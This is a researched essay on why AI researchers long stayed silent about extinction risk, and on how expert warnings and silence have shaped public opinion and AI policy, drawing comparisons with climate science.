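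Grace, Field and Michael did not ask anyone whether fear of an employer, ridicule or lost funding had kept them from speaking. The evidence for these explanations is individual testimony, which shows that such fears affected some people but not how many.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Pluralistic ignorance is easier to test, because researchers can ask people what they think and what they expect others to think, then compare the answers. Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements, then asked them to predict what share of their colleagues would agree. They pointed out that mistakes matter because a young researcher may avoid a topic that seems important if he or she wrongly believes that the field doesn't value it.

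Respondents made many large mistakes when predicting one another's views, including on criticisms of their own field. Only 17 per cent thought that enlarging existing systems could solve practically any important problem in language processing, but on average respondents had predicted that 47 per cent would. Some 67 per cent thought most research in their field was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had expected.

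On advanced AI, however, researchers predicted one another's views well. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, should be a significant priority for the field, and their predictions of their colleagues' answers were split in much the same way. Michael and colleagues concluded that researchers knew the subject was controversial and did not see either side as a fringe.

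They also asked whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six per cent said yes, and some of those who said no objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison. Michael and colleagues point out gaps between predicted and actual answers on many other questions, but mention none on this one. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents expected their work to do more good than harm in future, over 15 points more than they had predicted. They therefore overestimated their colleagues' pessimism, whereas pluralistic ignorance would require them to underestimate it.

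The one exception was government regulation of language technology, which 41 per cent of respondents supported. Respondents predicted this figure correctly on average, but nearly a third of them thought that fewer than one in five would support regulation. Researchers in that group who favoured regulation would have greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

The survey covers one branch of AI and about 5 per cent of the people in it, most of them academics and more than half from the United States. Its respondents may have followed public debates on Twitter more closely than their colleagues did, which would make them better at guessing their colleagues' views. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked a wider range of AI researchers how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about when machines would surpass people. Forty-four per cent said not much, 46 per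 cent a moderate amount and 10 per cent a lot. They did not say whether they thought others expected the machines sooner or later, so their answers can't show whether they were mistaken. Neither group of respondents estimated the odds of extinction their colleagues would give, which would be the most direct test. The available evidence gives little support to pluralistic ignorance as a general explanation for the silence before 2023.

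### Granovetter's thresholds

People can know exactly what their colleagues believe and still wait for someone else to speak first. In a 1978 article on threshold models of collective behaviour, the sociologist Mark Granovetter supposed that each person will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and called that number the person's threshold. The model applies equally well to speaking out.

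Suppose 100 researchers all share the same worry. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1 and will speak after one other person has, a third has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first researcher speaks, which is enough for the second to speak, then the third, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If one researcher's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the researcher with threshold 0 still speaks, but nobody is left who will speak after hearing only one other person. The two researchers who now have a threshold of 2 never hear a second speaker, so 99 researchers stay silent, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A survey of private opinion would find no difference between this group and the original one, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the original group was alarmed and this one calm.

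In this model, a prominent first speaker can matter far more than their own opinion would suggest. Suppose the researcher with threshold 0 is so respected that the others count him as two people. The two with a threshold of 2 then speak, which brings the count to four. That is enough for those with thresholds of 3 and 4, and eventually everyone speaks. The same person's silence could leave the whole group silent. But fame helps only if it raises the count to someone else's threshold. If nobody had a threshold between 1 and 9, a speaker who counted as two would still be the only one to speak.

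Hinton may have been such a speaker, since hundreds of people signed the statement on extinction within a month of his resignation. The model illustrates how his example could have set off the others, but doesn't show that it did, and nobody has measured researchers' thresholds. More than a thousand people had signed the pause letter before Hinton resigned, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given people a new reason to worry, so many of the signers might have spoken that spring without him. We would need to know when each person became worried, and whom they were waiting to hear from, to tell whether they influenced one another or reacted to the same event. Granovetter's model also allows for only one kind of speech, whereas the warnings in 2023 also prompted other researchers to disagree publicly.

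## What expert silence and expert warnings do to public opinion and policy

Most voters and officials never read surveys of AI researchers. They learn what experts think from the few who speak publicly, and they may take the silence of the rest as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. Experiments show that warnings about AI change people's views of the danger, at least immediately afterwards. There is much less evidence about how people interpret silence. The warnings' effect on policy is hard to isolate, because in 2023 officials were reacting to ChatGPT at the same time.

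### Experiments with warnings

Gebru and her colleagues complained in 2023 that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harms AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in the answers would come from the content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

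The table gives the effect of reading the headlines about threats to humanity.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe for humanity | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
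| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them had been false, three or four would have been expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so they also applied a stricter test, which the notes in brackets reflect. Only the rise in AI's perceived ability to cause a catastrophe clearly appeared in both experiments. The fall of 0.42 in May supports Gebru and her colleagues, but it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

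This is good evidence that readers can worry about both dangers. It doesn't fully answer the complaint, which was also about how powerful people use their limited time. A parliamentary committee that holds a hearing on one danger has less time for the other.

Gebru and her colleagues had also objected to describing programs as if they were agents. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about AI before and after reading a passage. Passages that described AI in human terms had little immediate effect on their opinions, but a passage that openly warned of AI's dangers had a substantial effect. The warning also led participants to describe AI in more human terms, which gives the critics some support.

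Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, warned an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spent about 13 minutes summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if its developers carried on largely unimpeded.

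The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range, but 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times, and the average rose only from about 51 to 57 per cent. People who were new to the subject changed their answers most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

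These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Some listeners may have felt pressure to give a higher number afterwards, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced.

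### Who gives the warning

Engagious, a research firm, came closest to testing whether it matters who gives the warning. In July and August 2026 it played scripts about AI to groups of American liberals and conservatives. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced their warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified.

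The comparison is rough, because focus groups are too small to measure an effect and the second script differed in other ways, and included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Company heads may also be poor messengers because they profit from AI. In September, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Many people took this for a blunder or for "fear marketing" before Anthropic sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton was harder to suspect of this because he had left Google. The pioneers plausibly have unusual influence over public opinion, but these experiments do not test that, because none of the researchers compared a warning from Hinton with the same warning from a stranger, or with one that LeCun then disputed.

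Worried people do not necessarily act on their concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. Public concern rose more in response to messages about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. All four work for communications or policy organisations, so they were partly advising fellow campaigners on what to say.

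### Polls from 2022 to 2026

Before ChatGPT, Americans did not rank AI among the greatest dangers. When the Centre for the Governance of AI asked them about 15 global risks, they gave harmful consequences of AI an average probability of 45 per cent, which tied with synthetic biology for the lowest on the list.

Since publishing *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory has asked small samples of about 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts how many people mention AI, robots or computers without prompting.

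| Survey | Share who named AI | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | GPT-4; the pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | Hinton's resignation; the statement on extinction; the Bletchley summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | Reasoning models; the call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | The attack on Hugging Face |

With 300 people, each figure could easily be three to five points too high or too low, and the group calls its method rough. The timing is still informative. The share rose by five points between December 2022 and April 2023, before Hinton resigned. It rose by only three points in the following year, when he, Bengio and hundreds of others warned of extinction, and a rise that small could be chance. The largest increases came later, as AI became more capable. If the warnings of May 2023 had transformed public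 awareness, the figure for April 2024 should have been higher. But worry about AI could have grown without raising the figure, because someone who has become worried may still think nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely to end humanity.

Many more people agree that AI is dangerous when a pollster suggests it than bring it up themselves. Kestin and Soares note that when YouGov put the exact wording of the statement on extinction to 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70 per cent agreed with it. Nine months later, only 15 per cent named AI unprompted. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed with the statement.

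By the autumn of 2026, concern about AI was widespread. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The pollsters' own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026), reported that eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and just as many wanted it to protect workers. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In all five surveys that Our World in Data compared, more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

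None of this shows how much the warnings contributed. To find out, pollsters would need to compare similar people who had all seen what ChatGPT could do, but only some of whom had heard the warnings. By the summer of 2023, anyone who followed the news had come across both. Pollsters also asked different questions in 2022 and 2026, so their figures don't form a single trend.

Many people were worried about AI for reasons other than extinction. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Axios noted that Americans were turning against AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction.

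### Silence in climate research

The nearest evidence on silence comes from climate research. In the late 1980s James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told the US Congress that human activity had begun to warm the world strongly. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalled an article headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", about a scientific meeting that followed. Participants told the reporter that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there, but they were bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". A friend from Hansen's home town, who had congratulated him on his testimony, felt bad when he read the article because he thought it showed that Hansen was wrong.

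Something similar happened in court when carmakers challenged California's emissions rules. Their lawyer used glaciologists' silence as evidence against Hansen by asking him to name one who publicly agreed that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't think of one, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails.

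Scientists can also reassure people by leaving something out of a forecast. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. It said the range excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which it did not think it could estimate, but journalists still reported that scientists had lowered their forecasts.

These stories show that some people take silence as reassurance, but not how many. They also don't prove that Hansen's colleagues were hiding their beliefs. Hansen assumed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount would double every decade after that. Over nine decades that comes to about 5 metres. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead, the total would be only about half a metre. Hansen admitted that he could not prove the doubling time. Richard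 Alley, a glaciologist who helped write the IPCC's report, said that "we don't know enough to give an answer". A scientist who refused to endorse 5 metres might have been reticent, or might not have known whether the figure was right.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for signs of excessive caution by comparing the IPCC's forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the panel had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC's first report had predicted too much warming, but more forecasts proved too low than too high. The researchers called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one because their profession values restraint. They had only a handful of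 comparisons, and they acknowledged that forecasts might also be too low for physical reasons.

AI researchers have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Simon was too optimistic about chess, and Poggio was too cautious about captioning photographs. Since the AI winters, however, researchers have had their own reasons to prefer undramatic forecasts.

### Telling people what experts think

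If silence misleads the public, telling people what experts believe should correct the mistake. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes an experiment with 10,527 people, some of whom read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. The last column, calculated from the effects, gives the chance that someone who read the message would give a higher answer than someone who did not. This would be 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

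| Outcome | Effect | Chance that a reader answers higher |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that climate change is real, caused by people or a crisis | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52 to 53% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | – |

Some participants also read that 88 per cent of experts call climate change a crisis, which made no further difference. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, which combines 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, reports similar effects of 0.55 on perceived agreement and 0.12 on belief. In *Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment with 2,545 people, up to about 40 per cent of the effect on belief came from the messages raising people's opinion of climate scientists, especially of their skill.

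If people respond to news about AI in the same way, hearing in 2016 that the typical researcher saw a one in twenty chance of disaster would have corrected their idea of expert opinion but done little for regulation. But the climate experiments may understate the effect of such news. Climate change was an old subject by the time of the 27-country experiment, and participants underestimated the scientists' agreement by only 12 percentage points on average. The message worked better on people who had not heard it before, and in 2016 hardly anyone outside AI knew that its researchers saw any chance of disaster.

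Expert reassurance can influence opinion too. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* reports two experiments in which people read that scientists agreed about the benefits of AI. Reading this increased their support for AI research indirectly, by making their beliefs about AI more favourable and giving them hope.

### Why AI is different

Nobody could honestly tell the public that 97 per cent of AI researchers agree about the danger. Field found that his respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they cannot. Of his respondents, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A campaign could quote that figure truthfully, but it would hide the split, because people who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could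 both agree with that statement.

People underestimate how much climate scientists agree, but they already see more danger in AI than AI researchers do. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate brief scenarios about AI in medicine, work, war and other fields. The experts consistently saw less risk and more benefit. Telling people what the average expert thinks might therefore calm them.

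Unlike climate scientists, AI researchers are building the thing they warn about. They know it better than anyone, but listeners may wonder why they don't stop. Axios compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Researchers inside a laboratory may say 10 per cent to express great uncertainty, while most people hear it as a safety alarm. Fermi and Rabi had the same misunderstanding about the chain reaction.

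### From warnings to policy

In 2016 the White House concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little influence on policy. Seven years later, political leaders were discussing extinction openly. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The link to the scientists is easy to document in Parliament, where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement on extinction in her speech that September. Bengio, Russell and Amodei had testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July.

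The editors of Nature objected that politicians should deal with present risks instead. The governments at the summit commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio has chaired ever since. The report regularly summarizes the evidence for governments, but it does not recommend particular policies or impose obligations on companies.

President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that included new standards for AI safety and security. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows that policies that depend on one leader's concern can end when that leader leaves office.

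Local officials also changed their minds in this period. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025).

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
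| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The second survey took place in the two months after Hinton resigned, when ChatGPT had been available for half a year, so both the warnings and ChatGPT may have influenced the results. Hatz and colleagues write that they cannot rule out other influences. A survey in April 2023, after GPT-4 but before Hinton's resignation, would have helped to separate the effects of the warnings and the new AI models.

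The officials' other answers suggest that extinction was not their main concern. Eighty-three per cent expected more surveillance in the coming decades, 69 per cent expected more misinformation, and their favourite policy was stricter protection of personal data. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and state legislators introduced another 191, of which 14 became law. Legislators had similar priorities to the officials. The new state laws that Hatz and colleagues mention include rules on police use of AI, automated profiling and faked political advertising. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026.

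Public opinion has had limited influence too. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but Ortutay and Sanders reported that Trump opposes slowing down because he fears it would give China an advantage. His government told the company heads much the same thing at the Security Council. People may support regulation even if they don't fear extinction. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious found that participants supported all six policies it described, such as mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

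The warnings therefore seem to have influenced policy mainly by reaching a few leaders directly, rather than by changing public opinion first. That would help explain why they led to a summit and a scientific report within months but very little binding law. A summit needs the agreement of a few governments, while a law must pass a legislature where companies lobby and members have other priorities.

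Warnings can also have legal consequences for the people who give them. In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits cited company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives to say less.

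### Whether earlier warnings would have helped

Hinton and Bengio could have said more in public after 2015, when few companies were building large models and much less money was at stake. Regulators and independent evaluators take years to train, so starting early would have helped. Many people also had no firm opinions about AI yet, and in both the Harvard survey and the climate experiments, people new to a subject were the easiest to persuade. If Hinton and Bengio had spoken up, sceptics could no longer have said that only outsiders were worried.

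But the prominent early warnings had modest results. Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Hawking all spoke out in 2014 and 2015. Their warnings helped bring money and respectability to safety research, but did not lead to limits on what companies could build. Some of the people who took the danger most seriously, such as DeepMind's founders and Dario Amodei, went on to build the most powerful systems. Earlier warnings from Hinton and Bengio might have led more such people to do the same.

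Speaking early can also hurt a scientist's standing and funding. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people saw the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. After Hansen published a 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy criticised it and reversed a decision to fund his research. He thought scientists who played down the danger did better at getting grants.

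In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that a large hole in the ozone layer could open that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused them of trying to create panic, and even another government scientist implied that their work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues, who recount the episode, point out that the chemistry was right and that a severe Arctic hole did open in 2011.

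*Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) describes the resulting argument among climate scientists. Hansen feared that reticence would leave society unprepared, while others thought it protected scientists' credibility. How much credibility a scientist should lose for a false alarm depends on how confident the scientist was. Suppose a listener thinks a scientist is equally likely to be a good judge of danger or an alarmist, and the scientist predicts a disaster within ten years that does not come. The listener should lose more trust if the scientist called the disaster nearly certain than if the scientist called it unlikely but possible.

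| Probability the scientist gave | Listener's confidence that the scientist is a good judge, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

If a good forecaster gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance, it should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so its absence is little evidence against the forecaster. Real audiences are less forgiving. NASA had said that an ozone hole could open, and its critics treated this as a failed prediction. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and her colleagues that a scientist who cries wolf too often loses the public's trust, "and the sky does fall in". But scientists also get little use from their credibility if they never risk it.

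An early warning from Hinton would probably not have brought regulation, because in 2015 he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and politicians rarely act on dangers that distant. It might have brought more students and money to safety research, which was short of both. It need not have damaged his reputation. He could have said in public what he told Bostrom and Khatchadourian at the Royal Society, and he has since had to take back only his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.
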